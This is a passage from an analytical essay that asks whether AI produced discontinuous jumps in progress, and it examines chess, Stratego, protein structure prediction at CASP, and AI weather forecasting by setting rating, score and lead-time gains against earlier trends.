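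In the first tests, the new version gained about 90 Elo points over 100,000 fast games. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) reports a full gain of 130 points over version 11, more than twice the 50 or 60 points that earlier releases had typically added. But 130 points is only about two years of progress at the rate of the Swedish list. The top rating on that list rose by 44 points in 2020, less than in an average year.

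Chess programmers adopted the same broad technology that transformed Go, but the rating record barely changed. They have since dropped the old approach, and Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, took first place on the Swedish rating list in 2022 by only three points.

### Whether chess had reached its ceiling

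Perhaps AlphaZero made little difference because chess programs had almost no room left to improve. Many experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect program could not get far ahead of a very strong one, because most of their games would be drawn. The Swedish list gives this idea some support, since its top rating rose only 13 points from 2020 to 2023.

However, Stockfish's developers kept finding improvements. They estimated that version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top program in 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. Versions 17, 18 and 19 each gained up to about 45 more. These figures come from the project's own tests against its earlier versions, so they may exaggerate the gains for the same reason self-play exaggerated AlphaGo's. Even so, they suggest that a program in 2017 could have been several hundred points better than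 Stockfish was then.

A ceiling also cannot explain why chess programs made no sudden jump in earlier decades. In 1984 the top program had the rating of an ordinary club player, almost 2,000 points below the top program of 2023. Programs had plenty of room to jump, yet they improved fairly steadily, taking more than twenty years to go from club level to well beyond the world champion.

### Stratego and DeepNash

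In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players learn what they are, and the weaker piece usually leaves the board. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, while an opponent in the poker game Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands.

Few people had tried to build a strong Stratego program before DeepMind did. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) found eight programs to test against. Five came from a 2012 Australian university programming competition, and two others had won small computer championships between 2007 and 2010. Such programs played no better than human amateurs.

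Hidden pieces also make self-play harder. The best move in Go depends only on the position, but in Stratego it also depends on what the opponent can guess, so a good player has to bluff sometimes and vary the bluffs at random. A program that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies without improving, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

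DeepMind's program, DeepNash, aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that does as well as possible against the worst opponent it could meet. Its training had three repeating steps:

1. The program starts from a reference strategy. Its reward for an action *a* becomes *r* − *η* log(*π*(*a*)/*π*ref(*a*)), where *r* is the ordinary reward, *π*(*a*) and *π*ref(*a*) are the probabilities that the current and reference strategies give to the action, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. This discourages the program from moving too far from the reference. A matching term with the opposite sign covers the opponent's actions.
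2. The program plays itself under these changed rewards until its strategy settles down.
3. The settled strategy becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

Researchers have proved that this sequence approaches a Nash equilibrium in simple games. DeepNash used a neural network to approximate it. DeepNash did not search ahead during play, because existing search methods could not handle so many hidden arrangements.

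DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of the eight programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon and ranked third there. DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, was premature in saying that AI had mastered the game. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

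### A superhuman program for under $8,000

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. One of its networks arranges the pieces and another chooses moves, and both learn from self-play. As in DeepNash, training discourages the program from settling on a predictable strategy too early. The main new idea was to coordinate the strength of this restraint with the size of each learning step. Both start high and fall together during training, which keeps learning stable without making it slow.

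Ataraxos also searches during play. A third network, trained on finished self-play games, predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. The program draws many possible arrangements from these predictions, plays out each candidate move under them, and averages the predicted results. It then adjusts its move probabilities slightly in favour of the better moves, much as in training. Search took a little over a second a move and raised the program's rating by about 120 points.

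| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepMind | Researchers at four US universities |
| Practice games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week and 4 GPUs for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |
| Demonstration games at World Championships | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

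Sokota and colleagues estimated DeepNash's cost themselves, partly from what one of its developers remembered. Even if their estimate is several times too high, the difference is still enormous.

The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and received a bonus for each win or draw. These conditions favoured him, and although 20 games is a small sample, the result is far too one-sided to be luck.

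### Why nobody can measure the Stratego jump in years

Stratego has no equivalent of the Swedish chess list. The only programs that both DeepNash and Ataraxos played many games against were the five from the 2012 competition. DeepNash won between 97.9% and 100% of its games against them, and Ataraxos won between 97% and 99%. Both won nearly every game, so this test does not show that Ataraxos, the later program, is better. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a direct match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

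If the opponents in the 2023 and 2025 World Championship games were equally strong, the two records would put Ataraxos nearly 400 Elo points above DeepNash. This comparison is rough because different people played, and the gain cannot be converted into years of progress without an earlier rate. Programs went from amateur to superhuman between 2012 and 2025, with few measurements in between, and steady work during that time might have produced a smooth curve. Stratego therefore shows a large gain in a small field, but not a measured discontinuity.

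### Investment and the choice of method

Stratego also went differently from Go, where a large laboratory supplied the staff and computers that hobbyists lacked. The large laboratory that worked on Stratego spent millions of dollars and fell short, and a small university team then succeeded for thousands of dollars. By 2025 the field was still much smaller than computer chess, but it was no longer neglected. It had lacked a method that could handle hidden information at this scale.

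Later work supports that explanation. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that reached superhuman play in an online strategy game with hidden information after a week of training on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Both teams wrote simulators that can process millions of game steps a second, so their programs got a great deal of practice on a small budget.

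Sokota and colleagues also tried their method on *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game for which other researchers had recently built strong programs. The best of these, PerfectDou from 2022, had beaten its 2021 predecessor by an average of 0.142 points a game. Ataraxos beat PerfectDou by 0.199. This improvement was only somewhat larger than the previous one, and it took longer to arrive. Two improvements are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern resembles AlphaZero's modest lead in chess.

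The choice of method may also explain part of the difference between chess and Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody wrote successful rules of thumb for judging Go positions, although hand-written rules worked well in chess. On this account, Go programs were weak because the available methods worked poorly for Go, and more researchers might not have helped much before 2006.

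Both explanations can be true, because investment produces steady progress only if extra work improves results. Chess programmers had a method that worked better with every improvement to the search, the evaluation and the hardware, so after decades of effort there was little left for a newcomer to gain at once. Even a large field could still see a sudden jump if none of its methods had worked on a problem and somebody then found one that did.

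## Protein structure prediction at CASP

A protein's shape largely determines what it can do. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, from DNA, but measuring its shape is slow and expensive, so for half a century researchers tried to calculate the shape from the sequence. Journalists often call this the protein folding problem. That name also covers the separate question of how the chain folds into its final shape, which AlphaFold did not answer.

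### How CASP works

In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods worked poorly in practice. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) says that some researchers may have "predicted" structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists started CASP in 1994 to prevent this.

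For each round, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon. In the 2026 call for targets, the organisers ask them to keep these structures out of papers, preprints and public databases until the predictions are in. The organisers publish only the sequences, and competing groups typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. They know each group only by a number and may not compete in the category they judge. The first sixteen rounds used 1,300 targets.

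Some targets have a relative whose known structure a program can use as a template. "Free-modelling" targets have no recognisable relative of this kind, so they are usually the hardest.

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, dates from 1998. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and looks at one carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. The score is the average of the four percentages:

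GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A hypothetical prediction that puts 30% of the atoms within 1 Å, 55% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and 95% within 8 Å scores 65, the average of the four percentages. One badly misplaced loop could make an average error very large, but it cannot ruin this score, because the other atoms still count.

Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, give a rough guide to the scale. A score of 20 is little better than random. At 50 the overall shape is right, at 70 the local structure is too, and above 80 the details are increasingly correct. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. CASP used a lower threshold in 2020, counting scores above 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

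### From templates to co-evolution

In the first CASP, predictions for proteins without known relatives were essentially random. Groups improved until about 2002, mainly by finding more distant relatives to use as templates. Overall progress then largely stopped until the 2016 round, according to Lupas and colleagues.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in the 2018 round, dates the recovery slightly earlier. His *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) describes roughly ten flat years for free-modelling targets before 2012, weak signs of progress in 2014 and a substantial advance in 2016. Even during the flat years, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reported that automatic programs were catching up with teams that adjusted their predictions by hand.

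The recovery came from using evidence of co-evolution. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may fall apart unless another mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years, amino acids that touch therefore tend to change together. Researchers can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species, look for pairs that change together, and infer which parts of the chain are in contact.

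From the start of CASP, scientists had the idea of using positions that change together to predict which ones touch, but indirect links misled them. If position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. From around 2010, new statistical methods analyzed all the pairs at once and separated direct links from indirect ones much better. Jinbo Xu's group and others then used deep neural networks to turn these signals into better contact maps. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best entrant's precision in predicting contacts between distant parts of the chain rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018.

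The slow decade had therefore ended before DeepMind entered CASP, and the size of AlphaFold's jump above the earlier trend depends heavily on whether that trend includes the slow years.

### AlphaFold in 2018

Most groups at the time predicted which amino acids touched and gave this information to a complicated folding program. The first AlphaFold instead predicted the probability of each distance between a pair of amino acids. It turned these probabilities into a smooth function that was lowest when the distances fitted the predictions, then adjusted the protein's shape until the function reached a low point.

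AlphaFold took first place in free modelling by an unusually large margin. AlQuraishi calculated that its advance was about 1.8 times the average gain between rounds from 2012 to 2016. That equals 3.6 years of progress in two years, so AlphaFold came only 1.6 years early. AlQuraishi warned readers not to rely on the figure, because it is based on a few recent rounds and the difficulty of the targets varies.

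The assessors, Lupas and colleagues, describe AlphaFold's performance in the 2018 round as "more incremental than transformational". They report that the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 before that round to over 60 in it, but several leading groups had adopted neural networks similar to AlphaFold's, and AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

AlQuraishi thought academic groups already had most of the necessary methods. Xu's group had independently started to predict distances, and Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a better folding program. Together the two groups might have rivalled AlphaFold, but groups tended to keep their discoveries secret until each contest ended.

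### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4, according to Lupas and colleagues and to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets, according to CASP's announcement, quoted in Helliwell's *DeepMind and CASP14* (2020). It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60.

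The organisers found the targets harder than in previous rounds, so an easy set of targets can't explain the result. The result also doesn't depend on the choice of score. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the programs on the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91, and the runner-up, David Baker's group, averaged 0.74. The gap was wider on free-modelling targets, where AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 and Baker's group 0.61.

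The assessors first saw the predictions under the label "group 427". One of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group either was close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas's laboratory could check for cheating because it had X-ray data from a protein whose structure it had failed to work out for almost a decade, so nobody could have known the answer. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, the laboratory readily solved the structure.

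The main difference from 2018 was what DeepMind trained the program to do. The first AlphaFold learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure then built the structure from them. Even good distance predictions could contradict one another, so that no real shape fit them all. Training also rewarded accurate distances, which were only a proxy for an accurate structure.

AlphaFold 2 joined the steps into one system that took in the related sequences and produced the positions of the atoms. During training, DeepMind could compare the predicted structure with the measured one, trace the error back through every step, and adjust all the steps together to reduce it. Researchers call this end-to-end training.

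End-to-end training alone was not enough. AlQuraishi had built one of the first end-to-end programs for proteins, but it did poorly in the 2018 contest, partly because it made little use of co-evolution. AlphaFold 2 combined end-to-end training with a network that took the related sequences directly as input, weighted some more heavily than others, and refined its prediction repeatedly.

### How many years early AlphaFold 2 came

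In 2018 AlQuraishi wrote that programs might predict the overall shape of most proteins well by about 2022, if the trend continued with AlphaFold's help. He expected the fine details to take longer. After the 2020 results, he recalled that he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. If that means 2027 to 2029, AlphaFold 2 reached them seven to nine years earlier than he had expected.

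AlQuraishi had not written this expectation down before 2020, and surprise can distort people's memory of what they expected. But the 2018 article gives his recollection some support, as it says that the field may have made no detectable progress towards the accuracy of about 1 Å that drug designers need. His view of the other groups was also realistic. He had expected the field to reach a median error of 4 Å by 2022, and in 2020 he judged that the second-best group was on course for that.

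Another way to estimate the jump is to extend the past trend in scores on hard targets. AlphaFold 2 raised these scores by about 20 points, from just over 60 to more than 80. The previous gain of about 20 points had equalled 1.8 usual advances, so a usual advance was about 11 points per round. At that rate, another 20 points would have taken 3.6 years, so AlphaFold 2 came about two years early. If the trend starts in 2002 and scores were already near 40 then, the field had gained 20 points in 16 years. At that rate, AlphaFold 2 came 14 years early.

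| Basis for comparison | When to expect results like AlphaFold 2's | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace from 2012 to 2016 | About 2022 | About 2 |
| AlQuraishi's written forecast, overall shape only | About 2022 | About 2 |
| AlQuraishi's recalled expectation, including details | 2027–2029 | 7–9 |
| Average pace from 2002 to 2018 | 2034 | 14 |

Both trend estimates are crude because they use rounded scores and treat every point as equally hard to gain. The shorter trend probably understates the jump, since the last details seemed much harder to get right than the overall shape. The longer trend probably overstates it, because it assumes that co-evolution would bring progress no faster than the methods of the flat years. AlQuraishi's expectation accounts for both problems, so about eight years is the most reasonable single estimate.

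That is just below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be on either side. AlphaFold 2 is therefore suggestive, but it does not clearly pass the test that AI Impacts said would change its mind. Most of the surprise did at least come from a single contest entry, whereas the gain in Go came from four versions of a program.

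Contests held every two years can also make progress look more abrupt than it was. If a group improves steadily but reveals its results all at once, outsiders see a sudden jump. This effect can account for at most about two years' worth of progress in the jump.

### How well the four properties fit

GDT_TS is a precise objective for the field, but a program can calculate it only for proteins whose structures somebody has measured. It is also an imperfect guide to usefulness, because a prediction can score well overall and still be wrong in the small region where a drug would bind.

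No fast, accurate simulator of protein folding existed. Physics determines how a protein folds, but the available formulas for a protein's energy were crude and the number of possible shapes was enormous. In the first CASP, energy calculations seemed to make predictions worse. Later physics-based methods worked for some small proteins but not for large ones. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold could not generate unlimited training data from exact rules.

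New experiments were also too slow and expensive to check predictions during training. Measuring one structure can cost millions of dollars, according to *CASP14*, the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's report from the 2020 conference. DeepMind instead trained and checked its programs using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 170,000 measured structures. For the first AlphaFold, DeepMind removed near-duplicates, which left about 31,000 protein domains, or separately folding parts, according to a DeepMind description quoted by Helliwell. It used 29,427 for training and kept 1,820 for testing.

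The archive was expensive to build. DeepMind has put the cost of measuring one structure at tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 each, 170,000 structures would have cost $3.4 billion, and at $100,000 each, $17 billion. This calculation is rough, but Lupas and colleagues also mention many billions of dollars in public investment.

Prediction cost much less. The Oxford report estimates that repeating AlphaFold 2's final training run on rented computers would have cost between $25,000 and $200,000, and that all the project's computing probably cost several million dollars. Even with salaries included, the data probably cost at least a hundred times as much as the project. The phrase "modest prior investment" therefore fits prediction but not research on protein structures as a whole.

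The 2018 contest had 98 predictors, according to *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019). AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with researchers in the low hundreds, worked on the problem, compared with the handful who had worked on Go. DeepMind's team had about ten people in 2018.

But these researchers had little money for computing and few professional software engineers. The Baker and Zhang groups said in 2020 that they trained their models on about four graphics processors for a couple of weeks, roughly a hundredth of DeepMind's computing power. Drug companies had an obvious interest in the problem, but AlQuraishi wrote that they spent "virtually no resources" on it. The field was larger than computer Go but small for a central problem in biology.

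CASP is the closest match to a fixed public benchmark. It had used the same main score for two decades, although the targets changed each round. CASP also kept the answers secret, so DeepMind could not have trained on them, which made its result credible.

Protein folding therefore supports a weaker version of the argument's first premise. AI can jump ahead even in a domain that is hard to simulate or verify if people have already funded a large archive of experimental answers. It could make similar jumps in other sciences with slow, expensive experiments once they have comparable archives.

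### A problem chosen for its score

DeepMind chose protein folding deliberately. AlQuraishi notes that the company likes problems with clear objectives and metrics, as Hassabis had said himself. Such problems are rare in science, but protein structure prediction had a public ranking every two years. It also had plenty of data, and by the late 2010s it had become mainly a machine-learning problem.

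This weakens the evidence that the four properties cause jumps. A strong laboratory that works mostly on problems with clear scores will have most of its successes on such problems, whether or not the scores affect the speed of progress. Testing the properties' effect would require equally strong teams to work on problems that lack them.

AlQuraishi made forecasts in 2020 that come close to such a test. He expected DeepMind to turn next to complexes, in which several proteins fit together. Predictions of complexes could be scored clearly, but there was only about a tenth as much data as for single proteins. He thought this step would be easier than the one AlphaFold 2 had just taken. He expected only partial success with small molecules such as drugs, where the data was worse and much of it belonged to companies. He was most doubtful about predicting the process of folding itself, since there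 was almost no experimental data to judge a program against.

### Progress since 2020

These forecasts mostly proved correct in the next two contests. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 round for CASP's organisers and compares it with earlier ones. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* covers the complexes in more detail.

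| Task | Progress after 2020 | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Small gain in 2022, almost none in 2024 | Median above 90, close to the limit of experimental accuracy |
| Complexes of several proteins | Very large gain in 2022, smaller gain in 2024 | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy |
| Proteins with drug-like molecules | Much better than a traditional program | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions were accurate enough for chemists |
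| RNA, a chemical relative of DNA | No clear gain from 2022 to 2024 | Poor unless a related structure was known |
| Molecules with several shapes | Mixed results in 2022 | Accurate new shapes for only one of ten targets |

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, extended the method to drugs, DNA and other molecules, but improved only slightly on AlphaFold 2 for single proteins. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that for every target at least one group had predicted the overall fold correctly. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that "things seem to have stalled" in the field as a whole.

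The contest has since changed. CASP's organisers (2026) say they want to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning still fails, such as predicting the complexes that antibodies form with antigens. In their call for targets, they discourage laboratories from submitting structures that AlphaFold 3 can already predict well. Choosing harder targets makes the contest more useful to researchers but harder to use as a record of progress, since average scores could fall while the programs improve.

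Results from the 2026 round came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best results. Mao and Yang give rankings but no accuracy scores, so their report does not show how far the field has advanced since 2024.

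### Why the gains slowed

Investment has risen enormously since 2020, but the field has produced nothing since then to match AlphaFold 2. In the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Couteiral, a biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, writes that Isomorphic Labs alone has raised $600 million and then another $2 billion, and estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices.

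GDT_TS scores for single proteins have little room left to rise. Laboratory measurements contain errors, and proteins move, so even a perfect prediction would not score 100 on every target. Once programs agree with experiments about as well as experiments agree with one another, GDT_TS can no longer show much improvement. This limit can't explain the poor results for RNA or the many failures with drugs, where scores could still rise substantially.

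Scarce data is a better explanation for those cases. Accuracy is highest for single proteins, which have the most measured structures, and poor for RNA, which has very few. In 2024 the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason deep learning does so badly on RNA. The whole archive has grown from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to about 240,000, but many of the new ones closely resemble old ones.

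General-purpose AI also relies on stored data to predict protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested leading coding agents on this task. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, which shows how hard it is to check a prediction without a measured structure.

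Couteiral doubts that data are the main obstacle, because companies now have so much money to collect more. On this view, the field has used up most of what co-evolution can offer. Evolution leaves a strong signal within a protein, a weaker one between proteins that bind each other, and none between a protein and a newly invented drug. In one computer experiment, researchers removed the parts of a protein that hold a particular molecule in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put the molecule in the same spot, as if they had memorised its position.

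These two explanations are hard to separate because tasks with little co-evolution also tend to have few measured structures. They may also describe the same problem, since co-evolution allowed AlphaFold to learn from a fairly small archive, and a program without it probably needs many more examples.

A crowded field explains less of the slowdown. In the 2024 contest, none of the 110 groups dominated, and the best were usually only slightly ahead of AlphaFold, as one would expect when many groups quickly adopt the same methods. But crowding should divide progress into smaller steps without reducing the total, and the total seems to have fallen despite the extra money.

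Some of the progress may be secret. Isomorphic Labs has reported that its newest system, IsoDDE, is about twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest and least familiar cases, but it has published few details. Companies also want to develop drugs, and they don't need to win a public contest to do that. In antibody design, couteiral describes a failed first attempt in 2023 and four companies with working methods about two years later, an advance that CASP's scores would not directly show.

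OpenBind, a British project, may soon help settle the question. It aims to measure 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules in five years, more than twice as many structures as the Protein Data Bank now holds in total. If predictions for drugs then improve suddenly, scarce data was probably the main obstacle. If they barely improve, couteiral is probably right that the field needs a new method.

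## Weather forecasting, a large field with a clear score

Weather forecasting has a precise objective, standard scores and decades of public records, but governments have invested heavily in it for generations. A small field is the only one of the four properties it clearly lacks. If modest prior investment made the jumps in Go and protein folding possible, AI should have improved weather forecasts more gradually.

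### Forecasting by physical simulation

At the start of the twentieth century, the scientists Abbe and Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, describe how this became the standard method:

1. A computer combines observations from satellites, weather stations and other sources with a recent short forecast, which fills the gaps between them. The result is an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, called an analysis.
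2. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies the equations for moving air, heat and pressure to work out its state a short time later. In 2015 each such step covered about half a billion points.
3. Clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid enter the calculation through simplified formulas.
4. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters run the simulation many times from slightly different starting states. The spread of this "ensemble" shows how certain the forecast is.

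Forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The trend is unusually well documented because weather services compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day. Researchers can also compare the services with one another using a shared, 20-year-old archive of ensemble forecasts (Snell 2026, *TIGGE at 20*).

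Large institutions produced this progress slowly. One improved technique for calculating the analysis took more than ten years to develop. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced it in 1997, and the French, British, Japanese and Canadian services and the US Naval Research Laboratory followed between 2000 and 2009. The costs include research staff, supercomputers and satellites. A weather satellite probably costs more than the total spent on computer Go before DeepMind.

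### Learning from past weather

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) points out that physical models improve with better equations and faster computers, but that a growing archive of past weather does not automatically improve them. A neural network can learn from that archive directly.

Most such networks learn from ERA5, a public dataset that ECMWF made by combining past observations with its physical model. It describes the global atmosphere hour by hour on a grid with points up to 28 km apart.

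GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes in two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the second. Each state contains about 235 million numbers. During training, the researchers compared each prediction with the ERA5 record and adjusted the network to reduce the squared error. They began with single predictions and gradually moved to sequences of up to 12, covering three days, in which each prediction served as input for the next. This trained the network to limit the errors that build up over a long forecast. Training on data from 1979 to 2017 took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, and the model could then make a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU.

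Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, reduces the build-up of errors by taking fewer steps. Its four networks predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. For a 56-hour forecast, it runs the 24-hour network twice, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice. Training took about 16 days per network on 192 GPUs, or nearly 300,000 GPU-hours for all four.

### Tests against the European Centre's model

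The standard score is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of *L* × (forecast − actual)²)

The average covers every point on the grid, and the weight *L* corrects for the smaller area that each point represents near the poles. A lower score is better. Both teams tested their models on data from 2018, which they had left out of training, and compared them with ECMWF's physical model, which was the most accurate in the world.

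*Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses as its main example a five-day forecast of the pressure pattern about 5 km above the ground. Pangu-Weather's error was 296.7, against 333.7 for the physical model. The best earlier AI model, FourCastNet, had an error of 462.5 even after averaging 100 forecasts. The journal version, *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023), reports that Pangu-Weather could typically forecast 10 to 15 hours further ahead than the physical model at the same accuracy, and more than 24 hours further for humidity.

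That test favoured Pangu-Weather in two ways. Pangu-Weather started from ERA5, while the physical model started from the analysis available when the forecast was made. Both forecasts were also scored against ERA5, so the physical model had some error before its forecast began.

To make the comparison fairer, Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 and the physical model against its own later analyses. They also chose starting times at which both models' inputs included observations from up to three hours after the start. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its error on the main pressure measure was 7% to 14% lower. Most of the combinations where it was less accurate were in the stratosphere, which was given the least weight in training.

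Squared error can also reward blurred forecasts. If a model predicts a sharp storm slightly too far east, squared error penalizes it both where it predicted the storm and where the storm occurred. A blurred forecast gets a smaller penalty, so a network trained on squared error learns to blur. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave each the best score. GraphCast still won on 88% of the targets, so blurring explains little of its lead.

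### AI forecasts in daily use

ECMWF soon built its own learned model, AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model ran as a test from October 2023 and became fully operational in February 2025, a little over two years after the first Pangu-Weather paper. Early versions sometimes predicted negative rainfall because nothing in their design prevented it. The developers added a final step that changes negative values to zero, which also made the rain forecasts more accurate.

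A 51-member ensemble version of AIFS followed in July 2025. According to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy of conventional systems, but European forecasting still relies mainly on the physical model.

ECMWF has since extended AIFS to ocean waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found that the system reduced errors in wave height by about 10%, equal to roughly one day of lead time. The forecasts were checked against buoys and satellites instead of another model's analysis, which makes the result particularly useful. In December 2026, ECMWF also announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

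The largest measured gains in general forecasting come from Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, whose live forecasts have been public since June 2025. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026) trained it to produce ensembles of 50 or more forecasts, using a score that rewards both accuracy and a realistic spread, which avoids much of the blurring. The model starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, as a real forecast must, and its training data stopped before each test year. In 2023 it was ahead of ECMWF's physical ensemble by 26 hours for three-day forecasts, 27 hours for five-day and 30 hours for seven-day.

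It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better. Five days ahead, its average position error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the physical ensemble. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using it during the 2025 season. They still benefit from physical models, especially for wind strength. At long lead times, an average of several existing models predicted wind strength better than WeatherNext Cyclones did.

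*Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* found similarly mixed results for NeuralGCM, which combines a physical simulation with neural networks. The model beat ECMWF's ensemble on rainfall for all 15 days of the forecast but did worse on other variables.

### Converting hours into years

One day per decade is 2.4 hours a year, so a gain of 12 hours equals five years of progress, before subtracting the years that actually passed.

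The elapsed time matters because each test used physical forecasts from before the AI model's release. Pangu-Weather came out in November 2022 but was compared with the physical model of 2018. At their usual rate of improvement, physical models would have gained more than ten hours of lead time in between. For WeatherNext Cyclones, about two years passed between the 2023 test and the first live forecasts.

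| AI model | Forecast | Gain | Years at the old rate | Years passed | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Up to 7 days | 10–15 hours | 4.2–6.3 | 4.4 | About 0–2 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 3 days | 26 hours | 10.8 | 2 | About 9 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 5 days | 27 hours | 11.3 | 2 | About 9 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 7 days | 30 hours | 12.5 | 2 | About 10–11 |

Pangu-Weather fell well short of the ten-year advance that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Even if physical models had not improved after 2018, it would have been only four to six years early. By 2025, the combined advance was close to ten years, and slightly more than ten for the longest forecasts.

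That total came from several models. WeatherNext Cyclones was only 15 to 17 hours ahead of GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, at these lead times. That lead equals six or seven years of progress at the old rate, before subtracting the time between the two releases. So no single model in the table made a ten-year jump over the best forecasts already available, and the advance as a whole is a borderline case.

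The estimate depends on a trend that Bauer and colleagues calculated in 2015, mainly from one pressure measure. The gains of WeatherNext Cyclones cover many variables and are measured with the score DeepMind trained it on, which probably favours it somewhat. The five-day result would be only five or six years early if physical models had recently been gaining a day and a half per decade, and about 20 years early if they had slowed to half a day. However, Alet and colleagues judge the model's gains of a day or more on cyclones comparable to the last decade of progress, which suggests that the old rate still roughly holds.

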